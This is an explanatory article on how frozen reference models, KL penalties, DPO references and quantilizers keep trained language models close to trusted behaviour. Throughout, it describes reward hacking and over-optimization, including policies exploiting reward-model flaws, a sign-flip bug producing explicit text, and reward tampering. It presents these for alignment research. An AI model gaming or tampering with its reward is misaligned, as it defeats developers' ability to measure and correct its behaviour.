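# Frozen reference models as a source of conservatism in AI alignment

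## What is a frozen reference model, and why do alignment methods keep one?

A frozen reference model is a language model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed while developers use it to train, filter, compare or monitor something else. It is usually an earlier version of the system they are working on. Several methods in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human needs and values, use such a model, usually for much the same reason. Developers have some experience of how the old model behaves and little of how the new one will, so they treat closeness to the old model, or a favourable rating from it, as a sign of safety.

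### Tokens and probabilities

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", where a model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. After "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77, so the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

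Over hundreds of tokens such products shrink until a computer can no longer store them accurately. Software therefore adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, and the sum is the text's log-probability:

log-probability = ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2) + … + ln p(token N)

The log-probability of "all the" is −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the text is under that model. A frozen copy is useful because a model can score text it did not write. Developers can run the frozen copy on another model's output to measure how probable that output is under the copy.

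### The order of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, shows the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completing the phrase "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which went through the later stages of training, gave only Bush's name and dates in office.

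The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called instruction tuning. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the text now consists of instructions paired with good responses. Some of these responses are refusals. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, reproduce a refusal to explain how to obtain someone's social security number.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which comes next, people or models standing in for them compare two responses to the same prompt. Developers train a reward model to predict which response they will prefer, then have the language model generate new responses and train it to make high-scoring ones more likely. The language model being trained is called the policy. It defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on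 the compared pairs themselves. For mathematics or code, developers can replace the reward model's score with an automatic check of whether the final answer matches the known one or the tests pass.

Training recipes have become messier than this sequence. OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, followed it closely, with about 10,000 instruction examples, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* contrasts it with DeepSeek-R1, which went through a short supervised stage, a long reinforcement-learning stage on reasoning problems, a second supervised stage on some 800,000 examples, and then more reinforcement learning. In several recipes from 2026, developers train nine or more specialist models and merge their skills into one. "The earlier version" can therefore mean any of a dozen checkpoints (saved states of the weights), and developers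 have to choose which one to freeze.

### Why a copy stays behind

Training maximizes a proxy reward, a score that only approximates what people want. Flaws in the comparison data would be enough to make the score inexact. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from a public dataset, where a prompt asks whether ketchup is a smoothie. The preferred answer falsely claims that in the US all processed foods in bottles are called "smoothies", and it was preferred because the alternative was just "Yes."

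A policy trained hard to maximize a reward will find and exploit errors of this kind in it. Researchers call this reward hacking. Past some point, increasing the proxy reward reduces what the proxy was meant to measure, which is called over-optimization. According to Lambert, the visible symptoms include repeated text, sudden changes of language, excessive special characters, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a wildly wrong answer.

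Developers can limit this by penalizing the policy for departing from its starting point, usually by subtracting a KL divergence term from the reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists the purposes of the penalty as preventing reward hacking, keeping responses diverse and making the optimization problem well-posed. The penalty helps with diversity because a policy trained only to maximize its score would do best by always giving the single top-scoring response to each prompt.

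The penalty measures how far the new model has moved from the old one, so the old weights stay in memory alongside the new ones. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard setup that holds four large models at once: the policy, the reward model, a critic that estimates future reward, and the reference. The reference only scores text and never updates, and engineers often compress it to save memory. The reward model is usually frozen too, but it rates how good a response is, while the reference supplies only how probable the response was under the old weights.

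### Measuring the difference

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over every possible response x, and using natural logarithms gives a result in nats. For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, refusing and complying. The reference refuses 99% of the time and complies 1%. After training, the policy does each half the time. Then KL(policy || reference) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01), which is about 1.61 nats.

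KL divergence is asymmetric. With the same two models in the opposite order, KL(reference || policy) is about 0.64 nats. It is therefore not a true distance, although people loosely call it "KL distance". Alignment training mostly uses KL(policy || reference), which averages over the policy's own responses. The penalty is large when the policy often produces something that the reference would rarely produce, and infinite when the policy produces something to which the reference gives zero probability. The penalty for dropping a response is small by comparison. If the reference splits evenly between two answers and the policy drops one of them entirely, the penalty is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

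It is infeasible to sum over every possible response, so training software samples responses from the policy, computes each one's log-probability under both the policy and the reference model, and averages the differences.

Perplexity compares a text with one model, where KL divergence compares two models. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp( −log-probability / N )

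Jurafsky and Martin, in *N-gram Language Models* (2026), a chapter of the same textbook, calculate perplexity for a toy language of three colour words. A model that gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and "green" and "blue" 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue". If the text instead has four blues and one red, the perplexity rises to about 6.6. A model that gives every colour an equal chance has a perplexity of 3 on both texts. Perplexity depends on the text and the model, so a high value means only that the model being used gave the text a low probability.

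### Conservatism

Conservatism here means preferring behaviour that people already know to be tolerable over behaviour that merely scores well. The LessWrong entry *conservative concept* describes a hypothetical AI whose task is to produce smiles. An unrestrained planner might fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces, while a conservative one would keep to the ways in which smiles already come about. It might administer existing drugs such as heroin, but it would not invent new ones. Familiar behaviour can therefore still be bad, and the entry claims only that the conservative planner ends up closer to what its designers intended.

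*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) takes its title from the same principle and applies it to policies that training keeps close to a trusted one. Quantilizers are another formal version of the principle. They sample from the better-scoring part of a trusted distribution instead of taking the top-scoring action.

Nobody can write out a list of every acceptable response a language model could give. A frozen model substitutes for that list because software can use it to compute, for any text, a number that measures how similar the text is to what we are used to.

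### Five roles

| Role | Frozen model | What developers compare with it | What a large difference triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty anchor | Usually the SFT model, sometimes an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint | The policy's probabilities for its own responses, during training | A deduction from the reward |
| DPO reference | Usually the SFT model from which DPO starts | The policy's margin between the preferred and the rejected response | A weak push on that pair if the policy's margin is well ahead of the reference's, a strong push if it is behind |
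| Text filter | Often a small base model | A prompt or document, scored by perplexity | The filter blocks, flags or discards the text |
| Baseline for comparison | The model as it stood before the fine-tuning in question | The fine-tuned model's weights, activations (internal signals) or outputs | Closer inspection of what training changed |
| Monitor | An older or weaker model, usually one trained for chat | A newer model's actions or reasoning, set against the monitor's judgement of acceptable conduct | An alarm, a blocked action or a human review |

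The "margin" in the DPO row is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that the DPO loss depends on the policy's margin minus the reference model's margin.

The models in the table's second column vary a good deal. Trusting a base model means trusting a prediction of what people write, and people write threats, scams and falsehoods. Pretraining doesn't mark these as worse than other text, although developers filter some of them out of the data. An SFT model has also been trained to imitate chosen demonstrations, so trusting it means trusting the people who wrote or selected them, and trusting that the model generalized from them sensibly. An aligned chat model has gone through preference training too. It is the most plausible of the three as a guide to acceptable conduct,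 but its probabilities no longer describe ordinary text, because training has pushed them towards responses that raters liked. A perplexity filter needs a good description of ordinary text and a monitor needs good judgement, so the right model for one can be a poor choice for the other.

### Four assumptions

Each role works only if certain things are true of the frozen model. Four assumptions account for most of these conditions, and the roles depend on them to different degrees.

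The *safety assumption* is that the reference rarely or never does the harmful thing. Staying close to the reference prevents harm only if this is true. The penalty anchor depends on this assumption most directly, and the literature often takes it as given. For example, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), in its account of standard RLHF, describes the reference policy as a safeguard against drifting too far from human-aligned behaviour.

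The *reliability assumption* is that the reference's probabilities or judgements are accurate on the inputs that occur in use. Text filters and monitors depend heavily on this assumption. Jurafsky and Martin compare simple word-counting models trained on Shakespeare with ones trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, and call such models "pretty useless" as predictors when the training and test text differ that much. Large language models handle a much wider range of text, but they too are often poorly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they assign do not match how often they are right.

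The *measure assumption* is that a policy close to its reference by the chosen measure is also close in the respects that matter. This can fail, just as a copied prescription with one misplaced decimal point matches the original in almost every character but gives ten times the dose. Suppose a policy matches its reference on 999 of 1,000 prompts, but on the last one always gives a dangerous answer that the reference would give one time in a thousand. The KL divergence is 6.9 nats on that prompt, but only 0.007 averaged over all the prompts. If the policy's only change were to open every response with a greeting the reference uses one time in ten, the average would be 2.3 nats, more than 300 times as large.

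The *independence assumption* is that the reference does not share the flaws that developers use it to limit or detect. This assumption can fail because the model under test is often trained from the frozen reference, so both share the same pretraining data. Jurafsky and Martin note that a model that repeatedly sees sentences like "The professor said that he" may come to associate professors with male pronouns only. If the frozen copy learned that association in pretraining and fine-tuning did not change it, both models give "he" the same high probability, and comparing them shows no difference.

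## What does the KL penalty do during reinforcement learning?

The penalty anchor affects the new model more directly than the other four roles do, because the frozen copy's probabilities are part of the quantity that training maximizes. A short derivation gives the exact policy that ideal training would produce, and that policy shows which of the reference model's tendencies remain after training.

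### The objective and its optimum

Let r(x, y) be the proxy reward for response y to prompt x. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximizes

J = average r(x, y) − β · KL(policy || reference)

where the average runs over the prompts and the policy's own responses. The coefficient β (beta) is the price of one nat, in units of reward. If β is 0.1, moving the policy 5 nats from the reference pays off only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.5.

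To find the best policy, take a single prompt and write π(y) for the policy's probability of response y and ρ(y) for the reference's. The objective becomes

J = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · ln( π(y) / ρ(y) ) ]

Maximizing J is the same as minimizing −J/β. Since r(y)/β equals ln exp(r(y)/β), we can fold the reward into the logarithm:

−J/β = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / [ ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ] )

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in square brackets need not sum to one. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

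π\*(y) = ρ(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Now −J/β = KL(π || π\*) − ln Z. Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π\*. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert calls π\* the "reward-tilted reference" because it is the reference's probability for each response, multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled so that the total is one.

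Suppose the reference model gives an honest answer with probability 0.9 and a flattering one with probability 0.1. A flaw in the reward model makes it score the honest answer 1 and the flattering one 2.

| β | Probability of the flattering answer under π\* | Average reward | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 1.12 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 1.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 1.94 | 1.96 |
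| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

A strong KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a weak one lets it give the flattering answer nearly every time, which raises the proxy reward. The flattering answer and the alternative are equally likely when the penalty coefficient β is about 0.46.

An answer to which the reference gives probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward, because zero times anything is zero. This is less protection than it sounds, because language models compute probabilities with a function called softmax, which in exact arithmetic never outputs zero. Suppose the flattering answer had started with a probability of one in a million. With β at 0.2, its probability would still be only about 0.00015. With β at 0.05, the reward gap of 1 would multiply its odds by exp(20), or roughly 485 million, and the model would give that answer more than 99% of the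 time.

The formula describes the policy that perfect training would reach, but real training can stop short of it. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tested this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), on a task where the reward was a classifier of positive sentiment and therefore known exactly. They estimated the optimum by sampling many continuations from the reference and reweighting them by exp(reward/β). After training on two million continuations, their policies still earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence from the reference, although longer training closed most of the gap.

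### Estimating the penalty and setting its strength

The reward model scores a finished response, but the penalty splits into one term per token, because the log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens. Suppose the policy writes three tokens to which it gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, and the frozen reference model gives the same tokens probabilities of 0.25, 0.9 and 0.5. The differences in log-probability are 0.69, 0 and −0.22, for a total of 0.47. With β at 0.1, training deducts 0.047 from the reward for this response. The difference can be negative for a single token or a whole response if the reference model gives it a higher probability than the policy does. Only the average over many samples approaches the true KL divergence. Developers watch that average during training, and according to Lambert a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

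Choosing β is harder than computing the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. So for some experiments they chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β:

error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

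If the target is 6 nats and the policy is at 9, the error is 0.5. The controller limits the error to 0.2 and raises β by 2%. If the policy is at 5.4 nats, the error is −0.1 and β falls by 1%. Because of the limit, β needs about 35 consecutive increases to double, so one noisy measurement cannot change it much. Ziegler and colleagues set the target at 10 nats for continuing stories in a happy tone and 6 nats for vivid description. For summarization, they went back to a fixed β, using 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

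With a controller, developers set a target KL divergence from the reference, and the controller adjusts the penalty coefficient β to keep the policy near that target. The method doesn't specify what the target should be. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control and discarded every run that finished with a KL divergence above 20, because in the researchers' experience higher values went with repetitive reward hacking. This cutoff is a rule of thumb from one project. Lambert reports that developers have since returned to a small fixed β or, in many recipes for reasoning models, dropped the KL term. For training against a learned reward model, though, most implementations still included the penalty in 2026, as Lambert notes in *Regularization*.

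### Where the penalty came from

KL control for generated sequences began with music. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs, but it repeated notes excessively and its tunes wandered. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following rules from a composition textbook, and penalized departures from a fixed copy of the original network. They knew the rules were an incomplete account of good music, and used the copy to preserve what the rules left out. In the original network's output, 63% of notes belonged to an excessively repeated stretch. After the combined training almost none did, and listeners preferred the new melodies. When a network was trained on the rules alone, the fixed copy assigned its notes probabilities close to those of random notes.

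Their second task was generating drug-like molecules as strings of characters, and the KL penalty helped less here. The model could exploit the reward by writing a single nitrogen atom over and over, or a long chain of carbons, and the researchers had to add separate penalties for these by hand. Even then, the trained model favoured simple, carbon-heavy molecules, partly because the fixed copy already assigned carbon a high probability, so the KL penalty for drifting towards more carbon was small.

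Ziegler and colleagues extended the method to a large pretrained language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They used the penalty to keep the outputs varied, to keep the policy within the range where the reward model was valid, and, in the story tasks, to keep the text coherent and on topic, since the human raters were judging only style. A sample from a run without the penalty reads "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

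An accident in that project shows that keeping text fluent does not make it safe. A bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the model was trained to produce the worst-rated text while still keeping it natural. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, and the model soon produced nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished. If the penalty had not kept the language natural, the output would probably have been gibberish, which is less harmful.

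Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, kept two of the purposes, which were to preserve variety and to keep summaries close to the kind the reward model had seen in training. To test what happens as the penalty weakens, they trained policies at a range of β values against an early version of their reward model and had people compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse while the predicted score kept rising. Eventually, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences.

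In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) used the same penalty at larger scale to train InstructGPT. They applied it at every token, with the supervised model as reference, to reduce over-optimization of the reward model. Performance on public language benchmarks still fell, so they added a third term to the objective that rewarded the policy for continuing to predict ordinary pretraining text. The penalty covers only the policy's responses to the prompts used in reinforcement learning, in this case customers' requests, so it doesn't directly preserve skills that those prompts don't exercise.

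These four projects introduced the penalty to keep text fluent and varied and to keep the reward model scoring text similar to its training data, not to prevent dangerous behaviour. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* describes the reference as a safeguard for human-aligned behaviour, which assumes that the reference itself behaves safely. A reference only has to write well to serve the original purposes, so it can serve them without meeting that assumption.

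### Training as a Bayesian update

The formula for π\* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result to give a posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the method should be understood this way, with the reference as the prior, exp(reward/β) as the evidence, and the aligned model as the posterior. Maximizing J amounts to variational inference, which approximates a posterior by finding the closest distribution within some family, here the distributions that the neural network can represent.

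Korbak and colleagues argue that the KL penalty prevents a loss of diversity. They point out that a policy trained on reward alone would collapse onto the top-scoring response even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible text. The collapse is therefore a separate problem from reward hacking, and a better reward model would not prevent it. They add that reinforcement learning degenerates without a KL term, while other methods that move a model towards a target distribution, but are not equivalent to reinforcement learning, get results comparable to those with the penalty. They conclude that KL-penalized training succeeds because it keeps the model close to a well-chosen distribution rather than because it maximizes reward.

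On this reading, training can fail in two ways. Developers can specify the wrong posterior, or specify the right one and approximate it badly, as Ziegler and colleagues' undertrained policies did. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account is preliminary. It gives little guidance on choosing β, and it doesn't explain other researchers' observation that reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

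Calling the reference a prior makes it easy to see what a bad reference does. For any two responses a and b,

π\*(a) / π\*(b) = [ ρ(a) / ρ(b) ] · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

If two responses to a prompt earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference. For example, if the reference writes code with a subtle security hole three times as often as the safe version, and the reward model cannot tell them apart, the ratio stays at three to one whatever the penalty coefficient β. The flaws most likely to survive are therefore those the reward model misses. If the reward model was built from the same pretrained network as the reference, the two may well share blind spots, so their errors cannot be assumed to be independent.

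Even when the reward penalises a bad habit, the KL penalty weakens the correction. If the reference model flatters 99 times out of 100 and answers honestly otherwise, the honest answer becomes more likely than the flattering one only when its reward is higher by more than β · ln 99, or about 4.6β. Lowering β makes the habit easier to remove, but it also increases the effect of errors in the reward. A single value of β sets the balance between the reference and the reward for every prompt and every kind of behaviour, although the reference may be the better guide on some and the reward model on others.

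In an early summarization experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, training amplified a behavior already in the prior. The original model sometimes copied sentences from the article, and raters liked the copied summaries because they were accurate. After training, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Raters preferred these summaries even to ones written by people, perhaps because copying is quick to check. The researchers called the trained models "smart copiers" and had wanted something better.

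### Measuring over-optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set out to measure how far a policy can move before more proxy reward does damage. Human ratings are too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of quality instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

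They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the unchanged starting model and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Best-of-n has a known KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 costs about 5.9 nats. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b for constants fitted separately to each method, the gold score followed these curves:

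best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · ln d)

Both formulas predict that the gold score rises, peaks and falls. In the best-of-n formula, the score returns to its starting value at four times the KL of the peak. The decline is slower in the reinforcement-learning formula, where the score returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000, a KL of 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula has a known defect, which is that its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

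Larger proxy models and more comparison data delayed or softened the decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. The peak came at nearly the same KL for a policy of 6 billion parameters as for one of 1.2 billion. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the reward model's failures outside its training data. If longer answers were always better in its training examples, for instance, it keeps rewarding length after length has stopped helping. This explanation agrees with the original reason for the penalty.

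They also tested the KL penalty itself, which they had set to zero in all their other experiments. A larger penalty made training settle at a smaller KL, much like stopping the run early, but it did not measurably improve the gold score at any given KL. It did raise the proxy score at that KL, which widened the gap between apparent and real quality.

In this set-up, then, the penalty changed where on the curve training ended but not the curve itself. It could prevent over-optimization only if the developers had picked a β that stopped the policy near the peak, and finding the peak requires a measure of quality other than the proxy. Anyone with such a measure could also stop training when it began to fall. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version. This slows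 the growth of KL from the starting point, so even the runs with no penalty were somewhat restrained.

Gao and colleagues are cautious about KL as a measure. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain, so a KL budget that suits one method can't be applied to another. They also recognize that a very small, well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially while staying within a small budget. The policies they tested were too weak to manipulate their reward models deliberately, and they expected that their fitted curves relating reward to KL might not hold for models that could.

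### What later experiments changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and related methods. With GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as that formula, so the evidence is stronger for the general shape than for the logarithm.

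The 2022 experiments had left open how the right budget depends on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an answer from a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

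where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons comes within a constant factor of this limit. While K is the smaller term, the gain grows with the square root of KL, as Gao and colleagues had observed. Once K passes the logarithm, the comparisons contain no more information to exploit, and further movement only risks over-optimization. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, which is slow. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

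Experiments on the data half of this law used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew roughly as √(ln M), which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. Plain ln M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, so the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact curve.

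Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a direct implementation of the π\* formula, which reweights responses already sampled from the reference. They did not train a policy, and they name policy training and human preferences as the next things to test. Their results support having a budget and give a rule for how it should grow, but do not settle whether an explicit penalty keeps to that budget better than stopping early.

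## If the reference is safe, how much safety does staying close to it buy?

If the reference is safe, staying close to it should keep the trained policy fairly safe, but how safe depends on how developers measure closeness. A limit on one measure can keep a rare disaster rare, while a similar-looking limit on another lets it happen most of the time.

### Quantilizers

The simplest limit caps the ratio π(y)/ρ(y), the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference's. If no response can be more than 100 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, then the probability of a disaster can also be at most 100 times what it was under the reference.

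Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, have this property. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by Taylor's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, motivates them with the example of an AI whose only goal is to make money on the stock market. An AI that maximizes that goal could crash the market along the way. A quantilizer instead ranks the possible responses by proxy reward and keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the reference's probability. It then samples from these in proportion to their probabilities under the reference.

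For example, suppose the reference chooses among plans A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the proxy ranks them D, C, B, A from best to worst. With q at 0.1, the slice contains all of D's probability and a third of C's, which is 0.05 from each. After rescaling, the quantilizer picks each of them half the time. If several plans tie at the edge of the slice, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their reference probabilities, whereas Taylor's definition breaks the tie arbitrarily.

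The safety bound takes two lines to prove. Let c(y) be the harm a response does, which is zero or more. The quantilizer divides the probability of whatever it keeps by q and drops the rest, so

π(y) ≤ ρ(y)/q for every y

Σ π(y) · c(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ ρ(y) · c(y)

Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the reference's. This bound holds even if nobody knows the harm function c, so it covers harms the developers never thought of, as long as the reference rarely causes them.

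Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee earns more proxy reward. A harm function can be 1 for a single response and 0 for all others, so a rule that satisfies the bound for every harm function must keep each response's probability at or below 1/q times its reference probability. A quantilizer earns the most reward possible under that cap because it raises the top-scoring responses to their limit, then the next best, until the probabilities sum to 1.

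The proof fails if unmeasured good can offset unmeasured harm. Suppose half of the reference's responses do unmeasured good worth 1,000 and the other half do unmeasured harm worth 1,000. The reference is harmless on average, but a quantilizer might sample only from the harmful half. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that when the unmeasured part of the goal has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the reference carries a guarantee.

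Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations and a flawed proxy. In one, a pinball game, a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers. The quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations on only one task, a hopping robot, with q at 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including the pinball game, the only task where the theory offers a guarantee. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the best demonstrations, and a network that only approximates the distribution of those demonstrations is not guaranteed to obey the cap.

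Repeated decisions are a bigger problem. If a model chose every token with q at 0.5, each token could become twice as likely as under the reference, and a particular sequence of 20 tokens about a million times as likely. So the cap has to apply to a whole response or, for an agent, a whole course of action. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions by assuming costs are independent, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the policy.

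### One disaster, several measures

Suppose a disaster has probability one in a million under the reference and probability P under the policy. We can merge all responses into two groups, disastrous and harmless, because merging never increases any of the divergences below. A policy can reach the resulting limit on P by multiplying the probabilities of all disastrous responses by one factor and those of all harmless responses by another, so these figures are the true worst cases.

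One of the measures is new here. The chi-squared divergence averages the squared deviation of the ratio from 1:

χ²(policy || reference) = Σ ρ(y) · ( π(y)/ρ(y) − 1 )²

If the only two outcomes are disaster and no disaster, and the probability of disaster is p under the reference and P under the trained policy, the chi-squared divergence of the policy from the reference is (P − p)² / ( p · (1 − p) ). The KL divergence is P · ln(P/p) + (1 − P) · ln( (1 − P)/(1 − p) ).

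| Limit on the policy | Calculation for p = 0.000001 | Highest possible P |
|---|---|---|
| No ratio above 100 | 100 · 0.000001 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |
| Chi-squared divergence of 100 | 0.000001 + √(100 · 0.000001) | about 1% |
| KL divergence of 1 nat | 0.095 · 11.46 − 0.905 · 0.100 ≈ 1 | about 9.5% |
| KL divergence of 10 nats | 0.763 · 13.54 − 0.237 · 1.44 ≈ 10 | about 76% |

The rows differ because the measures treat large probability ratios differently. Raising the probability of disaster from one in a million to one in ten multiplies it by 100,000. KL divergence takes the logarithm of that ratio, 11.5, and weights it by the new probability of disaster, one in ten. Even if disaster were certain, the KL divergence would be only 13.8 nats. Chi-squared divergence applies the same one-in-ten weight to the ratio itself, which gives about 10,000.

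Ten nats is a realistic amount. Ziegler and colleagues chose it as their target when training a model to write happy stories, and over a 500-token response it averages 0.02 nats per token.

The limits in the table are not equally strict, so applying several measures to one policy gives a fairer comparison. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 can have a KL divergence of 4.6 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 99. Its construction guarantees that the probability of the disaster is at most 1 in 10,000. From the KL divergence alone, we could conclude only that the probability is at most 38%.

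Best-of-n sampling has the same hidden advantage. A response can be selected only if it appears among the n draws, so its probability rises at most n times. Gao and colleagues used best-of-60,000 sampling, which has a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the reference but could raise the probability of this disaster to no more than 6%.

These are upper bounds, and a policy reaches them only if training pushes it towards the disaster. That happens when the disaster scores well on the proxy, which is the case the limit is meant to guard against.

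Total variation distance is an even worse measure. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any event. A limit of 0.1 lets the probability of the disaster reach 10% even if it was impossible under the reference, whereas any finite limit on KL divergence keeps it impossible. The quantilizer with q at 0.01 can be as far as 0.99 from the reference, close to the maximum of 1, so the same limit would rule out the safest policy considered here.

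Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result in their Theorem 2. When training maximizes reward under a limit on total variation distance from the reference, the only actions that become more likely than under the reference are those with the highest expected reward. Moving a percentage point of probability uses the same amount of the limit whichever action receives it, so moving it to any other action would yield less reward for the same distance. If the reward-maximizing action is one people don't want, such as tampering with the reward signal, all the probability that training moves goes to that action, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy.

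### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

A KL limit might still work if the reward's errors were small near the reference. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the limit's effectiveness depends on how often the reward model makes extremely large errors. The paper writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a level t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Incomes are a familiar example, since a few people earn thousands of times the average.

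If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, then for any target average reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. Such a policy copies the reference nearly all the time and rarely gives a response with a very high score. It can raise its average reward by about 10 by giving responses that score above t a fraction 10/t of the time. The two right-hand columns show the resulting KL divergence when the reference's chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed, and when it is exp(−t), which is not.

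| Score t | Frequency | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

If scores have a heavy tail under the reference, enormous scores are not very rare, so making them slightly more common requires little divergence from the reference, and that divergence approaches zero as the scores grow. If the tail is light, enormous scores become rarer as fast as they become more valuable, so the required divergence does not approach zero.

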